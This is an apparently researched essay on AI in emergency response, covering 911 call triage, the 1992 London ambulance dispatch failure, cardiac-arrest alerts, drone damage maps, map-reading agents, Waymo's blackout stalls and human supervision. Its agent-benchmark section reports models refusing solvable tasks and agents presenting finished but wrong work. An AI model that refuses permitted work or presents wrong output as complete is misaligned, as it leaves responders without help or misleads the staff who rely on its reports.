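Many calls in a surge report the same incident. The head of New Orleans's 911 service says each car crash there brings 20 or more calls, according to Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Filtering out the repeats saves a lot of time, but a later caller may be the first to see someone trapped in the back seat.

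### What AI does with the calls

CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated Into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls AI a "decision-support tool". Nashville has used AI to transcribe calls since June 2024. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant handled up to 40% of calls to the administrative lines. CISA also says AI translation lets call-takers in New Orleans and elsewhere process calls 70% faster because they don't need an outside interpreter, but it doesn't explain how this was measured.

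Some centres also use AI to pick out urgent calls. In Sumter County, Florida, software transcribes every 911 call and flags terms such as "cardiac arrest", so crews can set off while the operator is still asking questions, the county's 911 coordinator told McDowell News' *Emergency assistance*. In Route Fifty's *AI helps dispatch centers do more with less, El Paso official says* (2025), an El Paso official described a similar plan in which a person reads the AI's summary and then assigns the crews.

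Seoul has given AI a bigger role. Its "callbot", introduced in March 2025, can take up to 240 waiting calls during a surge, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting*. If it classifies a call as urgent, it connects the caller to a person for priority handling (Smart City Korea, 2025). The callbot doesn't send ambulances, but it influences who waits, which could matter just as much in a flood. A caller who describes a stroke as "feeling a bit odd" might wait behind somebody with a broken arm. When the city announced the pilot in July 2025, specialists were still checking the system's reliability.

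New Orleans has set much tighter limits. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a statement by the city's 911 agency, says the AI answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. The AI asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer except yes returns the caller to the queue for a human. It tells callers who say yes that they can hang up unless they were involved or have more information.

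This is a good design because a confused or silent caller reaches a person by default. The agency says its compliance team has heavily audited the tool since its introduction in autumn 2023, but its statement gives no error rate. The director says the agency won't use the tool for other 911 calls unless the agency can ensure that it works (Fasold, *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*). In a flood, therefore, the tool would do little except clear crash reports from the queue.

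None of these accounts describes a city that lets AI send an ambulance or fire engine by itself. A city may do so without publicising it, but people make that decision in all the official descriptions. In 1992, London gave a much simpler computer more authority than these cities give AI.

### London's dispatch failure of 1992

The London Ambulance Service wanted a computer to choose the ambulance for most calls, leaving only the most complex to a human allocator. The system tracked vehicles by radio, and crews pressed buttons to report their status. For months staff had used it alongside printed records and overridden its poor suggestions. At 07:00 on 26 October 1992, managers took away the printed records, rearranged the control room and told staff to use only the ambulances the computer proposed. The service knew of 81 unresolved faults, two of which it had classed as too severe for live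 operation.

Radio blind spots, overloaded channels and missed button presses soon left the computer with wrong information about the fleet. It sent two ambulances to one patient, or a distant ambulance when a closer one was free. This left fewer vehicles for the next call, so its choices got worse. Error messages piled up, slowed the system and scrolled off the screen before anyone could deal with them. Patients who were still waiting rang again, and the average time to answer a call peaked at around ten minutes. The service carried fewer emergency patients than its October average on both days of the breakdown, and the system's own mistakes had produced most of the extra calls.

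The software did not crash on those days. The inquiry concluded that it worked as its designers intended, but they had assumed almost perfect information. It crashed on 4 November because a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance was sent, and after three weeks there was none left. The backup computer failed to take over, and staff returned to paper. The crash came shortly after 2 a.m., so it caused little disruption. News reports linked patients' deaths to the breakdown, but the inquiry noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

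Staff had been correcting the computer's errors until 26 October, when managers gave it full authority and made those corrections very difficult. A modern system would locate vehicles more accurately, but it would still depend on crews to report when they were free. A city should therefore test dispatch software with some of the vehicle positions and crew reports deliberately wrong, and check whether the resulting mistakes spread to later calls.

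### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Giving a machine no authority can waste the information it provides. When someone's heart stops, a bystander can keep blood moving by pressing on the chest, but usually needs a dispatcher to recognise the problem and explain how. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* estimates that up to 25% of cardiac arrests go unrecognised in the first emergency call.

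From September 2018 to December 2019, Blomberg and colleagues ran a machine-learning model on emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, it estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from what the caller and dispatcher had said so far. If the estimate passed a threshold, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Over all the calls it processed, the model identified more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did but also raised many more false alarms.

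| Measure | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The alerts made little difference. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests when they saw an alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance, and they were no faster with alerts. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised all 318 arrests in the alert group instead of 296, and done so about 20 seconds sooner on average.

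The trial leaves open whether alerts help. It compared only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers already recognised most of those unaided. The trial was designed to detect a ten-point improvement, but even if dispatchers had followed every alert, the gain could have been only 9.5 points. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

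Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. More than four in five were false, and the tool gave no reasons for them, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. Distrust may be only part of why people ignore correct advice. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in the trial, they would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances over 16 months, an increase of 2.7%, and recognised 54 more arrests, or one for every 28 extra ambulances. A city might well accept this on an ordinary day, even though recognising an arrest doesn't always save the patient. During a flood, when no ambulance is free, other patients could die because of those 28 trips.

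The model also missed a quarter of all calls because of technical downtime, which published accuracy figures usually leave out. On its own, the model would have caught about 64% of cardiac arrests in Copenhagen, fewer than the dispatchers did.

### Mapping damage from the air

After a storm or earthquake, control room staff need to know which streets to search. Drones or satellites photograph the area, and software labels each building by how badly it is damaged. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, one drone team may bring back 350 gigabytes of images, far more than emergency managers can look through. CLARKE, a system that Texas A&M researchers trained on images from ten disasters, labelled buildings and roads after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024.

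Each disaster leaves different kinds of damage, so a model trained on earlier ones may do badly on a new one, a problem known as distribution shift. In *Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by having people help train a new model after a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi. The work took less than two hours per satellite scene. *HASTE* (2026) describes a newer platform that lets disaster analysts do this without writing code. But it notes that two of the main international services, run by the EU's Copernicus programme and the United Nations, still rely on expert interpretation to produce their maps.

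The Florida emergency managers who would accept 50% accuracy within a day don't seem unusual. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes training for 91 practitioners from 57 agencies. They showed little interest in the model's accuracy and mainly wanted its maps to fit the way they already worked. Of the 21 who completed a survey, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

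*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that a confident wrong map is more harmful than a late one or none at all, because declining a request loses minutes while a wrong map can lead to deaths. The paper doesn't measure that harm, and the Florida managers were giving opinions in an exercise, so neither side has shown what happens to people in a real emergency.

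Accuracy is also a poor measure of a map's usefulness. Suppose a storm destroys 100 of a town's 1,000 homes. A map that marks every home as intact is 90% accurate but doesn't help crews find the destroyed ones. Another map marks 560 homes as destroyed, including 80 of the 100 that are. It is wrong about 500 homes, so it is only 50% accurate, but a crew that visits the marked homes will find 80 destroyed ones, compared with about 56 if it visited 560 homes at random.

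How the city uses the map matters more. Crews who use it to decide where to go first will discover its errors when they arrive, and they will still reach the other streets later. But if officials use it to decide which streets need no search, nobody will be there to notice a mistake. A quick, rough map is therefore good enough for setting the order of a search, but a decision not to search a street needs much stronger evidence.

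Officials also need to know how inaccurate the map may be. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) describes nine drone missions in CURSE'26, an exercise across two US states. A data manager checked the AI's maps before sending them on, but the emergency managers usually had no direct contact with that person or the drone teams, and expected the maps to be correct. Someone who accepts 50% accuracy in a discussion may not realise that the map on the screen is that unreliable. The software also labelled only buildings and roads that were already on its base map. A destroyed caravan or new house could therefore be missing from the damage shown, and the map should clearly distinguish "undamaged" from "not assessed".

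### Agents that read maps

An AI agent could take on more of this work. If asked how many people live on flooded streets, it would find recent images, run a tool that outlines the water, lay the outline over a population map and add up the people inside it. Angelidis and colleagues reviewed twelve benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for agents that work with maps and satellite images, and many of the most striking results come from old models.

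| Problem | Result | Model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work that was wrong | One agent completed 79.7% of tasks but got only 25.4% of its tool calls right | GPT-4o (2024) |
| Right tools, wrong answers | 67.7% of tool choices were right, but only 9.8% of final answers | GPT-4o (2024) |
| Unanswerable questions | The model best at solvable tasks rejected only 17% of unsolvable ones | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) |
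| Trying again | Correct answers rose from 40% to 64.5%, and wrong ones from 16% to 26% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) |
| Longer tasks | The gap behind an expert's method grew from 7 points with two or three tool calls to 56 with eleven or more | Agents from a 2026 test whose models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash |

The first problem is especially awkward for a control room, because staff can easily mistake a finished map for a correct one. In a case study of an earthquake in Turkey, agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini finished all 120 tasks. But only 58% to 96% of their tool calls were correct, depending on the agent, and a supervisor who checked only whether the tasks were finished would have missed the errors.

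Errors build up over longer tasks. If each step is right 95% of the time and any mistake spoils the answer, a three-step task succeeds 86% of the time and an eleven-step task 57%. In DORA, the benchmark behind the last row of the table, the most common error was feeding a tool the wrong earlier result, for example by counting buildings inside the wrong outline. Giving three agents the correct order of tools improved their final answers by only one to four percentage points. The expert's method got 80.5% of answers right because the image-reading tools made mistakes, and a language model that plans better can't fix all of those.

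An agent should decline a question when the available data can't answer it. Clouds may cover the city, the latest image may predate the flood, or the image may be too coarse to show a car. But the agent shouldn't decline too readily. In one benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90% of the unsolvable tasks but also about 23% of the solvable ones.

Angelidis and colleagues conclude that a model's ability does not predict how well it recognises such questions. The evidence for this is limited, because each of their three comparisons covered only 8 to 11 models. One comparison found a moderate positive link, but the sample was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

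How readily an agent should decline to answer depends on whether staff have time to check its answers. Suppose one agent answers 90% of questions correctly and 6% wrongly, and leaves 4% to staff. Another answers 70% correctly and 3% wrongly, and leaves 27% to staff. A busy control room might reasonably prefer either.

The models in the review all predate late 2026, and current ones would probably get many more of these tasks right. But newer models wouldn't fix the gaps in the tests. Only one of the twelve benchmarks repeated its runs, so a city still couldn't tell from them how often an agent would give a different answer to the same question. Three included unanswerable tasks, and none checked whether an agent's confidence matched its accuracy.

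If a city had one agent summarise calls, another map the damage and a third draft orders for crews, a wrong address in a summary could send a crew to the wrong street. Testing each agent alone could make the group look much safer than it is. The city should also test them together and have staff check some of their output against the original calls and images.

### A ladder of autonomy and how to climb it

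Angelidis and colleagues propose that agents earn more freedom one level at a time. Each level is named for the role left to the human.

| Level | What the agent does | What it must show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Finds images and looks up facts | It says when no suitable image exists |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a map for an analyst to edit | Known accuracy, with uncertain areas marked |
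| 3. Consultant | Runs several steps, stopping at checkpoints | Consistent results on past disasters, and sensible refusals |
| 4. Approver | Produces a finished map for a person to approve | Agreement with analysts in live events, and evidence they can re-check |
| 5. Observer | Acts without approval | A record of few rejected outputs, and only low-risk tasks |

They judge that current evidence supports only the first two levels, apart from minor jobs such as discarding cloudy images. They object to relying on human approval because a person can check only what the agent shows. An analyst who sees a finished map without the image dates, tools and intermediate steps can do little more than agree to it.

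An agent would gain autonomy by passing tests in five stages. It would first repeat benchmark tasks, including unanswerable ones. It would then map past emergencies using only the images available at the time, and testers would compare its maps with those analysts delivered. Next, it would run during live events without releasing anything. After that, its maps would go through the emergency service's normal quality checks. Finally, it could handle low-risk tasks alone, but it would lose that freedom if its performance slipped. The service would set the pass marks.

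Repeating tasks matters because average accuracy hides inconsistency. If an agent gets a task right in c of n runs, the estimated chance that k separate runs are all correct is:

Chance that all k runs are correct = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that is right in four runs out of five has an average accuracy of 80%, but the estimated chance that three runs are all correct is 4/10, or 40%. A control room that sends an agent similar questions all night needs both figures.

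The same approach would suit emergency calls, because centres record them. In Copenhagen, the model detected 84.1% of cardiac arrests on recorded calls and 85.0% in live use, so the test on recordings predicted its accuracy well. But that test could not predict that dispatchers would recognise hardly any more arrests with the model's help. The proposed stages have a similar gap, since they measure agreement with analysts, time saved and corrections, but not whether the control room makes better decisions. A city could test this by showing the AI's output on randomly chosen shifts and comparing where crews went and how soon they arrived with the other shifts. It should also replay the calls from its worst night, because a tool that works on a quiet shift may not cope with 106 calls in an hour.

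## Whether people can supervise a fast system

Even an AI agent that passes such tests will make some mistakes, so a city will usually want someone to supervise it. That person may approve each action, veto actions, or take over when the agent fails. All three jobs get harder when events speed up, but for different reasons.

### Approval and the queue problem

Under approval, the machine acts only after a supervisor consents. The supervisor sees a request, usually with a proposed action and some of the data behind it, and can accept, reject or sometimes change it. The machine sets no deadline, but the danger grows while the supervisor decides, and emergencies tend to produce many requests at once.

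Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they clear 20 a minute. If an emergency brings 200 requests a minute, the queue grows by 180 a minute and reaches 1,800 after ten minutes. Even if requests then stopped arriving, the operators would need 90 minutes to clear the queue.

Working faster helps little. If the operators spend only 15 seconds on each request, 1,600 are still waiting after ten minutes, and the operators are probably approving many without reading them properly. Keeping up at the original pace would take 100 operators. A city can do better by asking its operators for fewer decisions. If nine in ten requests have the same cause, one decision can cover all of those, leaving 20 a minute, which ten people can handle. Software can also move urgent requests to the front if it can recognise them.

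### San Francisco's blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In uncertain cases, a car could send a remote worker a request to confirm that it should go, and it waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service and they had worked in smaller outages.

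The most detailed account is a filing to the state regulator by Waymo (2026). Signals started failing at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area.

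Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area at any time during those hours, so some accounts of the blackout were wrong to report this figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The total also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and after over 96% of the stops the car drove on by itself. Still, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the city's transport authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

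City dispatchers also had to wait on the telephone line for reporting such problems. They called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A city that relies on a company's staff to move a stalled car therefore needs a way to reach them that still works when the cars fail.

In March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for about every 43 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That may be enough when cars rarely need help, but in a power cut many need the same help within minutes. On the day of one power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, so most crossings went well, but the delays happened at about the same time. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking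 others. Operators might have needed to free them in a particular order, and a system that treats each car separately would not work out that order.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports this, since signals had been dark for hours before the surge and Waymo took nearly an hour more to suspend rides. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out. Cars there no longer need to ask about dark lights, a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

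This replaces thousands of small approvals with one large one and should prevent the same queue. But if the instruction is wrong, every car in the region will follow it. The 7,000 crossings suggest the cars can cope, though a person may have confirmed some of those.

### Vetoing a machine that is about to act

A supervisor with a veto has a fixed time to stop an action the machine has announced, and often can't change the action. If the supervisor does nothing, the action goes ahead, so unanswered requests don't pile up. But the supervisor has to spot wrong actions in time and leave the right ones alone.

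People often fail to spot errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the experimenters had told them the gauges were fully reliable.

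Professionals also follow wrong automated advice, though experienced ones do so less often. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Emergencies may not make people more careful about trusting a machine. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a building with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 volunteers followed a robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, although it had just guided half of them badly. The volunteers were members of the public, and trained staff might have been more sceptical.

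People also reject correct advice, as Copenhagen's dispatchers sometimes did. Kate Goddard and colleagues (2014) gave 26 British family doctors 20 invented prescribing cases and let them revise their answers after seeing computer advice that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy rose from 50% to 58%. The doctors changed a wrong answer to a right one in 13% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 5%. They would have scored 70% by always following the advice, so they lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

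Evidence from real control rooms is more encouraging. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts about possible collisions at five American air traffic control centres. Although 45% were false, the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more real ones or responded to them later. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. They were already following the traffic themselves, so they could check an alert against what they knew, which a duty officer who only watches for a countdown cannot do.

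Even a fairly good supervisor can make a system worse. In the invented city from the cost-loss examples, half the machine's alarms are false. Suppose the supervisor stops 60% of the needless actions and 5% of the necessary ones. Out of 100 planned actions, that is 30 needless ones and an average of 2.5 necessary ones. If each action costs 2, stopping the needless ones saves 60. But each necessary action would have prevented a loss of 90, so stopping 2.5 of them loses 220 after subtracting the cost of acting. If each action costs 44, the same supervisor saves 1,320 and loses 115. A veto is therefore most useful for expensive actions, such as evacuating a district, and can do harm when an action costs very little, such as telling people to go upstairs.

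### Taking over when the machine fails

A person who is supposed to take over sees a system that seems to be working, until an alarm sounds or they notice something odd. They then have full control, but before acting they have to work out what the machine was doing and what has gone wrong. How long they have depends on the danger, and some of that time may pass before they know they are in charge, as happened at IJmuiden.

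In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that designers can't automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators used to prepare for these tasks by running the process every day. After automation they mostly watch, and attention to a screen on which little happens fades within about half an hour. When the machine fails, they therefore have less practice and know less about the current situation than someone who had been in control all along. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

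Later research supports part of this argument. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' handling of the controls and scanning of the instruments were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation was flying kept these skills better. This suggests that control-room operators are more likely to forget how to diagnose a problem than how to work the switches.

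Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. If the AI caused the drop, doctors lost skill within months. But the study only compared two periods, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

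Researchers disagree about whether more automation generally makes failures worse. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people do worse when it failed, especially if the machine had been choosing actions as well as analysing information. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for this trade-off among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Because these operators were professionals working in crews, the result is probably a better guide to a well-run control room, though a study with few crews could miss a moderate effect.

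Bainbridge's argument also applies less to tasks that people would rarely do anyway. An emergency dispatcher who stops choosing ambulances loses practice they would otherwise get every shift. The crew of Rotterdam's storm surge barrier, which rarely closes, would need drills with or without a computer.

### Whether people and AI decide better together

On average, a person and a machine together have not made better decisions than the better of the two alone. An improvement over both might still have justified having a supervisor. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks, it measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in performance in standard deviations.

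| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Human and AI together against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 |

People did better with AI's help, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both in judging whether hotel reviews were fake and in identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. The combination probably did better on birds because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. On average, giving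 people the AI's explanations or its stated confidence made no significant difference.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for a city, because supervisors tended to make results worse in tasks where the AI outperformed them. AI has improved greatly since these experiments, so there will be more such tasks. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) ask why a person should be involved in these cases at all, unless there are ethical or legal reasons. A city has such reasons, but it should acknowledge that involving a person may make its decisions somewhat less accurate.

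Newer work is more encouraging. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether people had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than whichever of them performed best alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). The gap was wider when the AI also gave explanations (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

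These comparisons are between different studies, and several estimates are compatible with no effect. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Berger and colleagues also warn that people learn poorly from late or unclear feedback. Real emergencies are too rare to give staff much better feedback, so a control room could train them on hundreds of recorded cases with known outcomes.

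Cities could also combine human and computer judgements rather than ask one person to correct a machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI models outperformed either alone because the doctors and models made different errors. A city keeps that benefit if a forecaster writes down an estimate before seeing the computer's. Working this way takes more time, so it suits a decision about tomorrow's storm better than one about a failing power line.

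Another option, suggested by Vaccaro and colleagues, is to give AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better. Only three of the experiments tried a fixed division of this kind, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to show that it helps.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring a human supervisor can do harm. Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms and found that people mostly couldn't do what the policies required. A rule that doesn't work may still reassure the public, so an agency can justify adopting a faulty system by pointing to the person who is supposed to correct it, and then blame that person for the system's mistakes.

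Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its form of supervision works. The public and its representatives would review that case before the system went into use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) reach the related conclusion that the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act are ill-suited to agents that operate largely without people.

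California's response to the San Francisco blackout shows how little evidence a regulator may ask for. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during major disruptions, and the company described its response teams and procedures. Such a description does not show that the procedures would work with 200 requests a minute, but staff approved the expansion of Waymo's service in August 2026. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. Staff ruled this outside the scope of their review, which covered only whether the company's passenger safety plan met existing rules.

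One reply to Green is that better design can make supervision effective. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that supervisors need enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. A city can check much of this beforehand. At IJmuiden, for example, the operators could not see the gates. Sterz and colleagues mainly set out what an agency would have to prove, rather than rebutting Green.

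Green's proposal also has a weakness in emergencies, because it requires evidence for the new system but not for the one already in use. Valencia's procedure for approving alerts would probably have failed such a review. A city that refuses to automate until it has proof may keep a worse human process for years. It would be fairer to test both on the same recorded emergencies and count the misses, false alarms and minutes lost. Green is right, though, that a system should get no credit in that comparison just for having a human supervisor.

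### Arrangements for short decision windows

If people can't make a good decision in the time available, they can make it earlier. Pre-authorised action had a fairly convincing test in Bangladesh. Before the floods of July 2020, the World Food Programme had agreed what forecast would release money and who would receive it. When the forecast passed the threshold, the programme sent about 53 dollars each to more than 23,000 households, mostly before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that received nothing. The study compared getting money with getting none, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of deciding in advance. But the payments show that officials can commit to a forecast trigger and carry out the plan on time.

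Where some time remains, the machine can act automatically unless someone vetoes the action. The city can work out how long the official should have:

Time for a veto = time until the harm − time the action needs − safety margin

If water will reach a suburb in 60 minutes, sending a message and getting people upstairs takes 20 minutes, and the city wants a 15-minute margin, the official has 25 minutes to object. If this calculation leaves no time, as on a collapsing power grid, a veto is pointless. If it leaves several days, the city can require the official's approval instead.

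American F-16 fighter jets have used a version of this design since 2014. A computer predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls it up only when the pilot has almost no time left to act, and the pilot can override it. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Its success depends on the danger being very clear and the action being brief and nearly harmless, so it is much better evidence for automatic advice to go upstairs than for automatic evacuation. Evidence on veto systems in control rooms is thinner. In a simulation by Heath Ruff and colleagues (2002), people supervising up to four drones generally did better when the computer needed their approval to act than when it acted unless they vetoed it, but four drones are too few to create a queue like San Francisco's.

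A city can also limit what the machine may do, or where and when it may operate. In November 2026 Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Its cars had caused some traffic backups during the floods. The following week it paused service in San Francisco before the next storms arrived (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). Suspending service is reliable because parked cars don't send requests or block ambulances, but it works only for services that a city can do without. Drainage pumps have to keep running in a storm, so their controller needs limits on how far it can change the settings.

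The obvious way to prevent the loss of skill is to hold drills without the automated system, and the FAA has urged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand regularly. Evidence that drills improve real responses is limited. Elena Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of health emergency exercises and found that participants usually felt better prepared and knew more afterwards, but few studies had examined how they performed in a real emergency.

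SFCTA reports that San Francisco's supervisors, its city council members, have asked Waymo and city agencies to work with the transport authority on plans for major emergencies. These plans should include an exercise in which requests arrive as fast as they did in the blackout, because a drill with a few stalled cars would be too easy. Some exercises should also begin without telling the operators that the machine has failed. Casner's pilots had trouble recognising failures, and announcing the failure would leave out this step, which people are most likely to get wrong.

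## When sensors, networks or models fail during the crisis

Gauges, telephones and forecasts usually keep working in drills, but they may fail in a real disaster. On the evening of 14 July 2021, a river gauge at Altenahr in western Germany stopped transmitting during a flood that killed more than 130 people in the Ahr valley. Its last reading was about 5.75 metres, two metres above its previous record. Engineers later estimated that the river had peaked at around 10 metres, so a controller still using the last reading would have underestimated the peak by about four metres.

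A forecasting model can fail in an extreme event while appearing to work normally, which makes the failure harder to notice than a broken gauge, which is easy to spot once somebody looks.

### Why learned models miss the largest floods

Machine-learning models have few extreme events in their training data. Thirty years of records from a river have only about a one in four chance of including a flood of the size expected once a century. When such a flood comes, conditions differ from most of the data the model was trained on, a problem known as distribution shift.

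Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained a neural network on 196 Swiss catchments, the areas that drain into a river, and then gave it rainstorms of a size expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. However heavy the rain, the network could not predict a daily flow above 73 millimetres, measured as a depth of water spread over the catchment, even though its training data included a flood of 183 millimetres. In a catchment of 100 square kilometres, those flows would be about 84 and 212 cubic metres per second.

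The ceiling comes from how the network stores past weather. Its memory passes through functions with a fixed maximum, which also limits the output. Gates control how much new information enters the memory, and in extreme rain they kept much of it out. As the rain got heavier, the network predicted that a smaller share of it would become river flow, which makes little physical sense because soaked ground absorbs less. A larger network and more varied data helped but did not guarantee a realistic response. Google's river model uses a similar kind of network. Its much broader training data should raise any ceiling, but a city would still need to check that it does.

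Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. On a standard accuracy score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow, the network scored 0.84. A hybrid model that combined learning with equations for how water moves scored only 0.79 but did not show the shrinking response. Checking that a storm was within the range of the training data would also have missed the fault, because the ceiling on the network's predictions was below floods it had trained on. A city can ask its supplier to run the model on increasingly large storms and report where the predicted flow stops rising.

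*Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when it compared several models on real U.S. floods from 2009 to 2018. For floods rarer than once in 100 years, a purely learned model misjudged the peak flow by 59.4% and its timing by 5.5 hours. The team's own hybrid model reduced these errors to about 39% and 3 hours. The two models used different rainfall data, which may explain part of the gap.

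A comparison using the same rainfall data supports this. The US government's physics-based model correctly predicted nearly twice as many once-in-50-years floods as a purely learned model, and the hybrid correctly predicted a third more than the government's. A prediction counted as correct if its peak was within 20% of the true flow and within three hours of the true time. All these models used recorded rainfall, so live forecasts would do worse.

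*Community HydroAgent* (2026), which describes a language-model agent for flood forecasting, treats floods beyond the historical record as an open problem. It suggests that an agent could help decide when to rely on a physics-based simulation and when to ask an expert.

### Record heat, wind and cyclones

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested three leading AI weather models on cases from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for the month. Most of the AI models did better than Europe's main physics-based forecast in ordinary weather, but the physics-based forecast did better on records at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

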